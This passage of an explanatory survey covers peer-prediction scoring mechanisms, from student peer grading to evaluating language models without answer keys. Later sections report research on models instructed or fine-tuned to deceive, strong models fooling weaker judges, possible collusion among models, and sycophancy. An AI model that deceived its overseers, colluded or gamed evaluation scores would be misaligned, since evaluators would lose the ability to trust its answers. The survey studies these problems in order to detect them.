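In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a mechanism that removes the reward for always giving the common answer. Each student marks several essays without knowing how the mechanism will use each one. The mechanism gives two students 1 point each if they agree on a "bonus" essay that both have marked. It then compares one student's mark on a second essay with the other student's mark on a third, and subtracts 1 point from each student if those marks match.

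In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, one student marks essays A and B, and the other marks B, C and D. Both pass B, so each earns 1 point. The first student fails A, while the second fails C and passes D. Each loses 1 point if the mechanism compares A with C, because those marks match, but loses nothing if it compares A with D. The penalty averages 0.5, which leaves each student with 0.5. If both had passed every essay they marked, each would have earned 1 for agreeing on B and lost 1 for matching marks on the others, for a total of 0.

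In the class described above, honest students agree on the same essay 80% of the time and on two different essays 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, so each has an expected score of 0.055 per bonus essay. A student who passes every essay has an expected score of 0, whatever her peer does. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible reports and opinions are positively correlated, no pair of strategies has a higher expected score than mutual honesty. The only other pair that scores as high is for both students to report every pass as a fail and every fail as a pass.

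This guarantee fails for ordinary grades. A student who gives an essay 1 out of 5 has reason to think her peer might give it a 2, so both can gain by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition that rules out this strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five.

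Their own mechanism, *Correlated Agreement*, counts two reports as matching if they occur together on the same essay more often than by chance. A 1 and a 2 would then match, so students gain nothing by merging them. No strategy earns a higher average score than honest reporting, and reporting without reading the essay earns a lower one.

Even these guarantees assume that students' opinions are no more detailed than the reports they can give. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study the more realistic case in which a person has a detailed opinion but must report it as a yes or a no. For several well-known mechanisms, most of the equilibria found under the simpler assumption then disappear.

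### Fair on average and fair in the result

Under the bonus-and-penalty mechanism, honesty is the best strategy in the pass-or-fail class, but students' totals are a poor guide to who read the essays. An honest student expects 0.055 per essay, but each payment is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Over 40 essays with independent payments, she expects a total of 2.2 and has nearly a one in four chance of finishing below zero, which is the expected total for a student who passes every essay without reading it.

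*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) argues that researchers had concentrated almost entirely on incentives and neglected this problem. It introduced the term *measurement integrity* for how well payments measure the quality of reports. Payments might only separate better-than-average graders from the rest, or they might rank everyone. In a more detailed measurement, the gaps between payments might also show how much better one grader is than another.

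The usual guarantees are about expected payments, but students care about the grade they actually get. As Burrell and Schoenebeck put it, an A with 80% probability and an F with 20% probability is not the same as a B. On the common American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F 0, the gamble averages 3.2, slightly better than a B. But a student who deserves a B and receives an F has a legitimate complaint, even if the mechanism is fair on average.

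A course also provides little data to average over. Burrell and Schoenebeck say a course typically has around ten assignments, with each student grading three to six submissions per assignment.

### A simulated class and a real one

The first experiment simulated a class of 500 students so that the researchers would know what grade each submission deserved. Each submission had a true score from 0 to 10, averaging 7, and four students graded it. Each grader had a personal bias, so some tended to be generous and others harsh. Graders who put in more effort got less noisy impressions of the work. The researchers measured a report's quality by the squared distance between the grade and the true score.

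Everyone reported honestly in this experiment, so it tested only measurement. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated 50 semesters for each length from 1 to 15 assignments, and compared these mechanisms:

- **Squared error**, a simple baseline, penalizes a student by the squared distance between her grade and the average of the four grades for that submission. Some real courses use it, although it comes with no guarantee of honesty.
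- **Output agreement** was the other baseline.
- **Peer Truth Serum** pays for agreement, but pays more for agreeing on a rare grade.
- **Divergence pairing** builds on the bonus-and-penalty idea. It estimates how much more often two grades occur together on the same submission than on different ones, and pays more when this ratio is high. The researchers tried four versions with different formulas for the payment, one of which imitates Correlated Agreement.

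They also built versions of squared error and divergence pairing that use a statistical model of how students grade.

Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen student from the more accurate half of the class gets a higher payment than one chosen randomly from the less accurate half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

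In the researchers' charts, the AUCs averaged over all semester lengths lie between roughly 0.65 and 0.95. Squared error and its model-based version did best, and in longer semesters their payments had an almost perfect linear correlation with accuracy. Most of the peer-prediction mechanisms did worse than output agreement. Only two mostly beat it, and both were model-based versions of divergence pairing, named Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Hellinger after the formulas they use.

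The Hellinger version was much better at ranking students than at measuring the gaps between them, because it occasionally gave a student a hugely negative score. An instructor could use it to rank students but shouldn't convert its scores directly into marks.

*Determinant-based Mutual Information* has one of the strongest honesty guarantees in the literature, but in its original form it measured nothing. It multiplies the determinants of two tables that count how often each pair of grades occurs. With eleven possible grades and only four submissions per student, the tables are nearly empty and the determinants are always zero, so everyone gets a payment of 0. Burrell and Schoenebeck had to reduce the grades to "below average" and "at least average" to make it work, and even then it didn't measure quality particularly well.

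The second experiment used real grades from four semesters of an undergraduate algorithms course at Northwestern University. The classes had between 49 and 94 students, who gave about 10,900 peer grades in total. The researchers converted all the grades to a scale of 0 to 10 and treated each submission's final grade as its true score.

The results were much noisier, with average AUCs between roughly 0.45 and 0.80, so some mechanisms were close to chance. The five mechanisms whose payments best ranked students by accuracy were the same as in the simulation. The two squared-error mechanisms came first, followed by output agreement and the KL and Hellinger versions of divergence pairing with a model, with no clear order among those last three.

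The real data may favour squared error somewhat. Instructors set some of the final grades, but an algorithm set others using the students' own grades. On the submissions the algorithm graded, a student who was close to her peers would also tend to be close to the "true" score, even if they were all wrong. Squared error also did best in the simulation, which doesn't have this problem.

How well a mechanism measures quality also depends on the definition of quality. In a further simulation, Burrell and Schoenebeck tested whether payments ranked students correctly by effort instead of accuracy. After ten assignments, the best mechanism, squared error with a model, put about 65% of pairs of students in the right order in a typical semester. A careful grader can be unlucky or biased, so payments that track the accuracy of her grades are a weaker measure of her effort.

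### What students could gain by misreporting

To test incentives, the researchers simulated classes of 100 in which between 10 and 90 students misreported. They then switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded how many places she gained in the ranking by payment. They tried six strategies:

- giving everyone a 10
- giving everyone the average grade
- *hedging*, or moving each grade halfway towards the average
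- correcting for one's own bias
- adding random noise
- merging neighbouring grades

The table combines these results with those on measurement. The gains are approximate, since Burrell and Schoenebeck show them as charts.

| Mechanism | Guarantee of honesty | How well payments tracked accuracy | Largest average gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | None | Very well | 40 places or more |
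| Squared error with a model | None | Very well | 40 places or more |
| Output agreement | Under a strong condition | Moderately | About 50 places |
| Peer Truth Serum | Weak | Poorly | About 30 places |
| Divergence pairing with a model, Hellinger version | Approximate | Fairly well | About 20 places |
| Divergence pairing with a model, KL version | Approximate | Fairly well | Essentially none |

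Once most of the class was giving everyone a 10, doing the same worked well under every mechanism in the table except the KL version. Hedging was the more practical danger, because under the squared-error mechanisms it worked no matter how many others did it. Adding noise never helped, and correcting for bias made little difference.

When the researchers changed one student's reports at a time in the Northwestern data, squared error and output agreement again rewarded misreporting in every semester. Peer Truth Serum and the model-based versions of divergence pairing mostly didn't. A student gained less by giving everyone a 10 here, because the other students had given ordinary grades.

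Hedging is an odd kind of dishonesty because it can make grades more accurate. Suppose a student has the impression that a submission deserves a 3 in a class where the average is 7. Her impression is noisy, so her best estimate of the true score is somewhat higher than 3. In a class like the simulated one, a grader of average effort would have a mean squared error of about 2 if she reported her impressions and a little over 1 if she hedged. Her hedged grades are better by the researchers' own definition of quality, so squared error correctly rewards them.

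Hedging becomes a problem when all the students do it, because weak work then gets too high a grade and excellent work too low a grade. For example, if four students hedge on a submission that deserves a 3, their average is about 5. The instructor wants each student's raw impression, because averaging four impressions already removes much of the noise. Hedging also makes it harder to tell which students are working hard. In the simulation that measured effort, once 40 of the 100 students hedged, the Hellinger version of divergence pairing arguably replaced squared error with a model as the best measure.

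These experiments show that a student could gain by misreporting, but not how many students would. The simulated students couldn't learn from experience or mix strategies, and the Northwestern students never received payments from any of these mechanisms. Real students could also coordinate on something easy to see, such as the number of typos, and Burrell and Schoenebeck didn't model this. Failures in the simulation are more informative than successes, because a mechanism that can't measure quality in a simple class of honest students is unlikely to do so in a real one.

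Evidence from experiments with real incentives is limited. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which students earned extra credit for grading quizzes. Those rewarded by an early form of Peer Truth Serum graded more accurately than those rewarded by simpler methods. The study didn't establish whether these students were more honest or just tried harder. In another experiment, people coordinated on uninformative reports to exploit a peer-prediction mechanism.

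### The trade-off and how a model eases it

The mechanisms that measured accuracy best were also easy to exploit, and most of those that resisted misreporting measured accuracy badly. Burrell and Schoenebeck call this an "apparent" trade-off, because they observed it in particular mechanisms and didn't prove that it must exist. They also tried several new mechanisms, including a squared-error rule with a small bonus, meant to discourage hedging, for grades far from the average. None did much better at both measuring accuracy and resisting misreporting.

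Part of the explanation is how each mechanism uses the data. Squared error uses the distance between two grades, so every report provides some information. Output agreement treats a 6 and a 7 as a complete mismatch, just like a 1 and a 7. Divergence pairing must estimate a ratio for each of the 121 possible pairs of grades, and most of those pairs rarely occur in one class.

The researchers reduced the amount of data needed by using a statistical model that others had developed with grades from the online course platform Coursera. The model assumes that true scores follow a bell curve and that each grader has a fixed bias and a fixed reliability. These few quantities are enough to calculate how likely any pair of grades is, even if that pair has not appeared in the data. For squared error, the model also corrects each student's grades for her estimated bias before they are compared with the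 estimated true scores.

Adding the model made all four versions of divergence pairing harder to exploit. The KL and Hellinger versions, which had measured accuracy less well than output agreement, now mostly measured it better, while the other two still measured it poorly. Squared error was easy to exploit with or without the model.

The simulation was a favourable test of this approach. The researchers deliberately generated the grades with a different model from the one the mechanisms used, but the two models have a similar structure, and the researchers chose some settings to suit the simulated class. The Northwestern results are therefore important support, although that test was also favourable because the mechanisms used a bell curve fitted to that semester's final grades, which an instructor wouldn't have in advance.

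Letter grades can destroy the incentive to be honest even under a truthful mechanism. In the pass-or-fail class, Peer Truth Serum would give a reward of 1/0.85, or about 1.2, for agreeing on a pass and 1/0.15, or about 6.7, for agreeing on a fail. An honest student expects 1.22 per essay, while one who fails every essay expects only 1. But the honest student gets the top reward 5% of the time, and the one who fails every essay gets it 15% of the time. A student who needs the top reward on one essay to earn an A therefore has the best chance if she fails it without reading it.

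Zhang and colleagues show that a lottery can fix this. The mechanism rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then gives a final score of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Honesty gives the best chance of getting 1, so it is the best strategy for any student who prefers a higher final score to a lower one. However, the lottery makes the scores less precise. If two students have rescaled scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the weaker one gets 1 while the stronger one gets 0 about 12% of the time. The lotteries that Witkowski and colleagues proposed for forecasting contests have the same drawback. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by splitting the questions into groups, running a separate lottery for each, and averaging the results.

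The trade-off may be milder for other kinds of report. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes a mechanism for people who rank a list of items. It pays each person according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as a peer, and it has the stronger guarantee that Zhang and colleagues wanted. In simulations with long lists, its payments also changed more with report quality, relative to their random variation, than those of the other mechanisms tested. On real sushi rankings, the average payment fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking.

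### Estimating a proper score without the answers

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) ask how to calculate scores from the proper scoring rules used for forecasts when nobody knows the outcomes. If a method for this worked, its scores would keep both the incentive and the measurement properties of the original rule.

Suppose an organiser can't see the outcome x but has a stand-in z that is sometimes wrong. Let a be the chance that z says no when the answer is yes, and c the chance that it says yes when the answer is no. If S(q, x) is any proper score for a report q, the surrogate score is

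- [(1 − c)·S(q, 1) − a·S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − c) if the stand-in says yes
- [(1 − a)·S(q, 0) − c·S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − c) if the stand-in says no

These formulas cancel the stand-in's errors on average. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.9, and the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is true. Her Brier score would be 0.01 for a yes and 0.81 for a no. Her surrogate score is −0.26 if the stand-in says yes and 1.08 if it says no. If the true answer is yes, she averages 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08, which comes to 0.01 when the scores aren't rounded first. If it is no, she averages 0.81. Both averages match the Brier score she would have received if the organiser knew the answer.

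But individual scores are noisier. The gap between her two possible scores has grown from 0.80 to 1.33, and it grows further as the stand-in gets less reliable. So telling two forecasters apart takes more questions with the surrogate than with the ordinary Brier score.

The stand-in comes from a randomly chosen peer. If that peer reported 0.7, the mechanism draws a yes with 70% probability. The stand-in's error rates are unknown, but Liu and colleagues show how to work them out from how often peers' stand-ins agree. Suppose 30% of the events happen and every stand-in is wrong 20% of the time. Then one peer's stand-in is yes on 38% of the questions, two peers' stand-ins are both yes on 22%, and three are all yes on about 16%. An organiser can measure these percentages without knowing any outcomes.

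Only two explanations fit those three figures. One is true, and the other is its mirror image, in which 70% of the events happen and every stand-in is wrong 80% of the time. To choose between them, the organiser only needs to know whether more or less than half of the events happen.

With enough people and questions, honest reporting is then each person's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports contain some information. The proof assumes that the questions are similar and independent, that each person uses the same strategy throughout, and that people's errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. When they do, they agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, so the method overestimates their reliability and favours people who share the mistake.

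Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of real forecasts and quiz answers with known correct answers. They hid the answers, calculated surrogate scores and compared each person's average surrogate score with their average true score. For the Brier score, the correlation was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets. The next best method reached that level in at most 6 sets, and Correlated Agreement and Peer Truth Serum in none, although the researchers note that those two weren't designed for this purpose. Surrogate scores also identified more of the best forecasters.

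The surrogate scores shrank the differences between people, so a gap of 0.10 in true Brier scores showed up as about 0.08. As with WOMAC, a test on past forecasts can't show how people would respond to the method.

### Choosing the proper rule closest to an instructor's marks

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, so a designer can choose the one that measures best while still rewarding honesty. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for written peer reviews. Its setting is easier than ordinary peer prediction because an instructor has also reviewed each submission, and the instructor's review serves as the correct answer.

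Instructors can mark a student's review out of 10, but these marks aren't a proper score, because a student might raise her mark by guessing or by padding the review with irrelevant comments. Lu and colleagues want a score that gives nearly the same marks without rewarding guessing or padding.

They build on an earlier method called ElicitationGPT. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews for an assignment as a list of points, such as "part B is correct". It then checks whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A proper scoring rule grades the review on each point, treating silence as a report of how often the point is true across the class.

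Suppose part B is correct in 80% of submissions. One of the earlier method's rules would give these scores:

| The student's review | Part B is correct | Part B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 0.625 | 0 |
| Says it is wrong | 0.375 | 1 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't checked part B has an expected score of 0.5 whichever she chooses, so she gains nothing by guessing. Finding an error earns more than confirming a correct answer, because errors are rarer.

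The *Aligned Scoring Rule* keeps this structure but lets the six numbers in the table vary from point to point. A computer searches for the numbers that minimize the mean squared error between the total score and the instructor's marks, while keeping the rule proper. The problem is convex, so an ordinary search won't get stuck on a second-best solution. The fitted rules gave more weight to the work's correctness than to its clarity.

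The data came from 22 assignments in two algorithms courses, with 516 student reviews. The table compares the aligned rule with two versions of the earlier method and with giving every review the same mark:

| Method | Mean squared error (marks out of 10) | Correlation with instructor's marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Scoring Rule | 1.730 | 0.717 | 0.622 |
| Same mark for everyone | 3.741 | – | – |
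| ElicitationGPT, averaging over points | 9.541 | 0.294 | 0.301 |
| ElicitationGPT, using the student's best point | 18.360 | 0.213 | 0.207 |

The aligned rule was typically off by about 1.3 marks, compared with 1.9 for giving everyone the average. The earlier method's errors were large partly because nobody had fitted its scale to the instructor's marks, but its correlations were also much lower. All three methods are proper, so these differences reflect only how well they measure. When Lu and colleagues fitted the aligned rule to a language model's marks instead of an instructor's, the correlation was similar, at 0.705.

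These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each assignment has 10 to 12 points with six numbers each, so the computer adjusts at least 60 numbers to match about 23 reviews. The constraints limit these adjustments, but a rule this flexible can still fit chance patterns in the data. Lu and colleagues don't report a test on reviews left out of the fitting, which would show how well the rule predicts an instructor's marks on new work.

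The guarantee of honesty also requires the language model to read the instructor's reviews correctly and to misread a student's view of any point less than half the time. The rule also assumes that a student either knows whether a point is true or knows only how often it is true in the class. Lu and colleagues say that the reviews in their data fit this pattern, but a student can be 90% sure that part B is correct. Under the example rule above, she would do best to say that it is correct without mentioning her doubt, and she would get the same score as someone who was certain.

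## Scoring language models by how well their answers predict each other

Peer prediction needs no answer key, so it could help developers assess language models whose answers are too hard for people to check. Developers usually have another model judge such answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker judge. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted a payment designed by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu to both train and evaluate models.

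### How the payment works

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Each round of scoring involves three roles:

- The **source** is the participant whose answer is being scored.
- The **target** is another participant.
- The **expert** is a separate model that estimates the probability of the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.

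The source's payment is

**log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)**

The source's reward is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The algorithm goes through every combination of source, target and expert, and a participant's score is its average reward as a source. The method can also reward experts with the log score, a proper scoring rule, but the experiments didn't do this.

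The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with answers from two students, "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target), followed by a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers calculate the probability the expert gives to the exact text of Bob's answer, then repeat the calculation with a second prompt that leaves Alice out. Answers were typically 300–1,000 words long, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

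The second term adjusts for how predictable the target is, much as ForecastBench subtracts the market's error on each question. It doesn't change which report is best for the source. Without this term, participants could all score well by giving the same stock answer every time. Schoenebeck and Yu gave it a coefficient of 3. Qiu and colleagues dropped the coefficient to make the score a more stable metric. This removed one of the original guarantees, but honesty remained an equilibrium.

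### Right on average, wrong on one question

Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no, the two answers are equally common, and any two participants agree 80% of the time. An expert given these figures first assigns the target's answer a probability of 0.5. After seeing the source's answer, it raises that probability to 0.8 if the two answers match and lowers it to 0.2 if they don't. The score is therefore ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for a match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for a mismatch.

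The expected score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or 0.19, for an honest source and −0.64 for a source that always reverses its honest answer, so the incentive favors honesty.

On a question that the target got wrong, a source with the right answer gets −0.92, while a source that made the same mistake gets +0.47, so the wrong answer gets the higher grade.

Averaging over many questions fixes this if the participants' mistakes are unrelated. Two participants who are each independently right 89% of the time would agree on 80% of questions. Right answers would then score 0.31 on average and wrong ones −0.76. But suppose 90% of models share a misconception on some group of questions, and the expert can't tell which questions these are. On those questions, right answers average −0.78 and the shared mistake averages +0.33, however many questions there are.

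With an ideal expert, the score also can't rank two participants. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often their two answers occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Swapping the participants doesn't change this ratio, so both get the same score on every question, even if one of them is always right. Their scores can differ only if there is a third participant or the expert's probabilities are imperfect.

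This is surprising, because the method's main intuition is that well-informed people can predict the mistakes of others. In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a circle of radius 1 rolling once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, but people who say three are unlikely to predict that others will say four. A rule based on who can predict whom would therefore identify the better-informed person. The payment formula loses this asymmetry when it subtracts the expert's first prediction.

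### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer that only it knows, and that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of personal answers is (a *shared prior*). Honest reporting is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment.

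The proof shows that an honest source's expected score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting the answer can't add information about the target's answer, so it can't raise the expected score.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. Their second theorem allows beliefs to differ if they are drawn independently from one population and don't vary too widely. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy, given enough participants and experts. Suppose that prior probabilities for an answer in the 80% example differ by at most a factor of two, and that we want to be 95% sure nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, which is about half the score for honesty. The theorem's formula then gives roughly 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts. Fewer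 may be enough, but the training experiment had four participants and one expert.

The theorems also assume that a participant has no information beyond its personal answer. But a model's personal answer might be yes while it assigns a 90% probability to the target saying no. In the example above, its expected score would be +0.33 for saying no and −0.78 for saying yes. Long written answers may reduce this problem, because a model can give the right answer and also explain the common mistake.

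Qiu and colleagues describe a related gap in their slides. If a participant knows something that nobody else does, reporting it can't help predict anyone else's answers, so it adds nothing to the participant's score. Training on this score therefore gives a model no incentive to share its unique knowledge, and evaluating with it gives the model no credit for having any.

The theorems also don't rule out collusion. They cover one participant changing its strategy while the others stay honest, and reports that depend only on the personal answer. They don't cover models that coordinate on some other feature of the question. The slides suggest using a large and diverse group to address both collusion and unique knowledge, but describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

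### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four copies answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 domains, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. They used the correct answers only to check the results. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a judge with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

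This is good evidence that the payment can be useful in training, but it does little to test the incentive theorem. The researchers scored a fixed set of answers and trained on those, so the model had no chance to discover new ways of raising its score. The training worked because the payment, used as a measurement, ranked the better answer above the worse one often enough. Qiu and colleagues take the result to suggest that the method withstands optimization pressure, but training on a fixed set of answers applies much less pressure than rewarding a model for each new answer it writes.

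### Ranking models by size and accuracy

The next experiment involved only evaluation. Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and Mistral-7B was the expert. Across the 85 domains, the 405B model generally had a higher average score than the 70B model, which generally scored higher than the 8B model.

Qiu and colleagues write that, from theory alone, one would expect the evaluation to work only for models trained on the peer-prediction reward, which these models weren't. The researchers tried it anyway because peer-prediction training had barely changed ordinary Llama models, which suggested that such models already behave roughly as the reward encourages. The small change could also mean that the reward has little effect on a model that isn't deceptive. In either case, the ranking by size is separate evidence that the scores carry some information about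 quality.

Size is only a proxy for quality, so the researchers also compared scores with accuracy. Averaged by domain, the two had a correlation of 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. An evaluator could therefore rely on the scores much more in some subjects than in others.

Scores for single answers were much less informative. The table shows their correlation with whether the answer was correct, for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

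| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a statistical artifact, because a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a variable that is either 0 or 1. This explains only a small part of the gap. If half the answers are right and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness. The artifact also can't explain the negative correlation found with a 7B expert, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

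### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

The third experiment tested whether the scoring method penalizes deception. Each test used copies of one model (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-2B or Gemma2-27B) as participants, some instructed to be honest and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest.

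A model used as a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and learns little from an informant, but a weak juror has to rely on one. An honest informant therefore helps a weak juror more, and a dishonest one does more damage.

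This trend has exceptions. In another test, the researchers paired one honest and one deceptive copy and counted how often the honest one scored higher. With Qwen2.5-7B participants, it did so on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters but only 44% when the expert had 3 billion, although both experts were smaller than the participants. The best result was 81%, with a 7B expert and 1.5B participants, so the deceptive copy still scored higher on about one question in five.

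Honest answers might score well only because they resemble each other and are in the majority. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. They also used MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than from a prompt. The results showed a similar trend. None of these deceptive participants had more than 27 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on a current frontier model.

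The researchers also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest participants scored higher when there was one liar, but the liars scored higher when there were two or three. With the smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest participants still scored higher when there were two liars, but results were mixed when there were three.

With that smaller expert, they also tested incentives directly by comparing a participant's score with what it would have got by switching to deception while the others stayed the same. Honesty scored better on average in every mix, including the one with three liars. A participant in that group would have had a reason to be honest, even though an evaluator couldn't reliably tell from the scores who was honest.

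### Later tests of similar payments

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same log-ratio formula as a metric for peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, with a reference text in place of the target's answer. They compared the scores with human ratings, then tried to raise the scores without adding content, for example by appending filler sentences, exaggerating claims or rephrasing the text. They also checked whether removing or corrupting information lowered the scores.

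| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations it failed to penalize (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio formula | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Yes-or-no matching of whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Yes-or-no matching of single statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |
| Four language models as judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

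On every dataset, the log-ratio formula agreed with human ratings less than any judge did, but it was much harder to manipulate. Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar trade-off among mechanisms for peer grading. The two matching methods use a model to check whether a text fits its own reference and whether it fits an unrelated one, and the score is the difference. Both methods resisted every manipulation, but matching whole texts missed many degradations, while matching single statements missed only three. Part of the whole-text method's resistance may therefore come from insensitivity to any kind of change.

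As a training signal, peer prediction has also reduced *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) sampled a group of responses from one model, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. It scored them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. After training, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

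Unlike the Llama experiment, this one rewarded the model for new answers during training, so it better tests the mechanism as an incentive. Honesty is an equilibrium under all the mechanisms tested, but that didn't predict which ones would reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum also reduced it, while two versions of a third mechanism, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that larger rewards for rarer answers make the difference, and note that they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset.

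*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the log ratio to weight training examples rather than as a reward. Three small models answered maths problems in turn, and the last answer, written after seeing the others, served as the reference. Each model then trained on its own responses, with *more* weight on those that did less to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. These gains don't show whether training a model to maximize the log ratio would make it more truthful.

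### When models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction is a poor metric on questions where models share a misconception, and several studies suggest that shared misconceptions are common. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that when several models got a question from the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On a small set of expert-level yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 5.7%, where guessing would give 50%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

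A model that reports a misconception it holds is being honest. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the truth. A model trained to maximize this score might therefore learn to give the answer it expects from others, even when it has reason to think that answer is wrong. This is a prediction, because the researchers tested ways of combining answers, such as majority votes, and not this score.

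Adding more models helps less when they are alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the problem could grow as models improve.

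*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Such correlations need more careful interpretation, because even perfect forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 0.7 probability, they miss the outcome by the same amount whether or not it happens.

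Models can also agree about something other than the truth. *Internal Coherence Maximization*, a related method, labels a dataset without an answer key by searching for labels that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a dataset contains a feature that stands out to the model more than truth does.

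Agreement is still useful on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. The solution they agreed on was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the generating model's own most common answer and 30.0% for a single model acting as checker. This may be because wrong answers to AIME problems are more varied. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when a model's most common answer was wrong, it made up 20–63% of that model's wrong answers on AIME, compared with 65–87% on MATH.

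## One language model trained on five proper rules

The same report is best under every strictly proper rule, but the rules differ in how much they penalize other reports. For example, two forecasters might predict 20 events that all happen. Forecaster A gives each event a probability of 0.75, while Forecaster B gives 19 of them 0.95 and the last one 0.001.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
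|---|---|---|
| A | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.394 |

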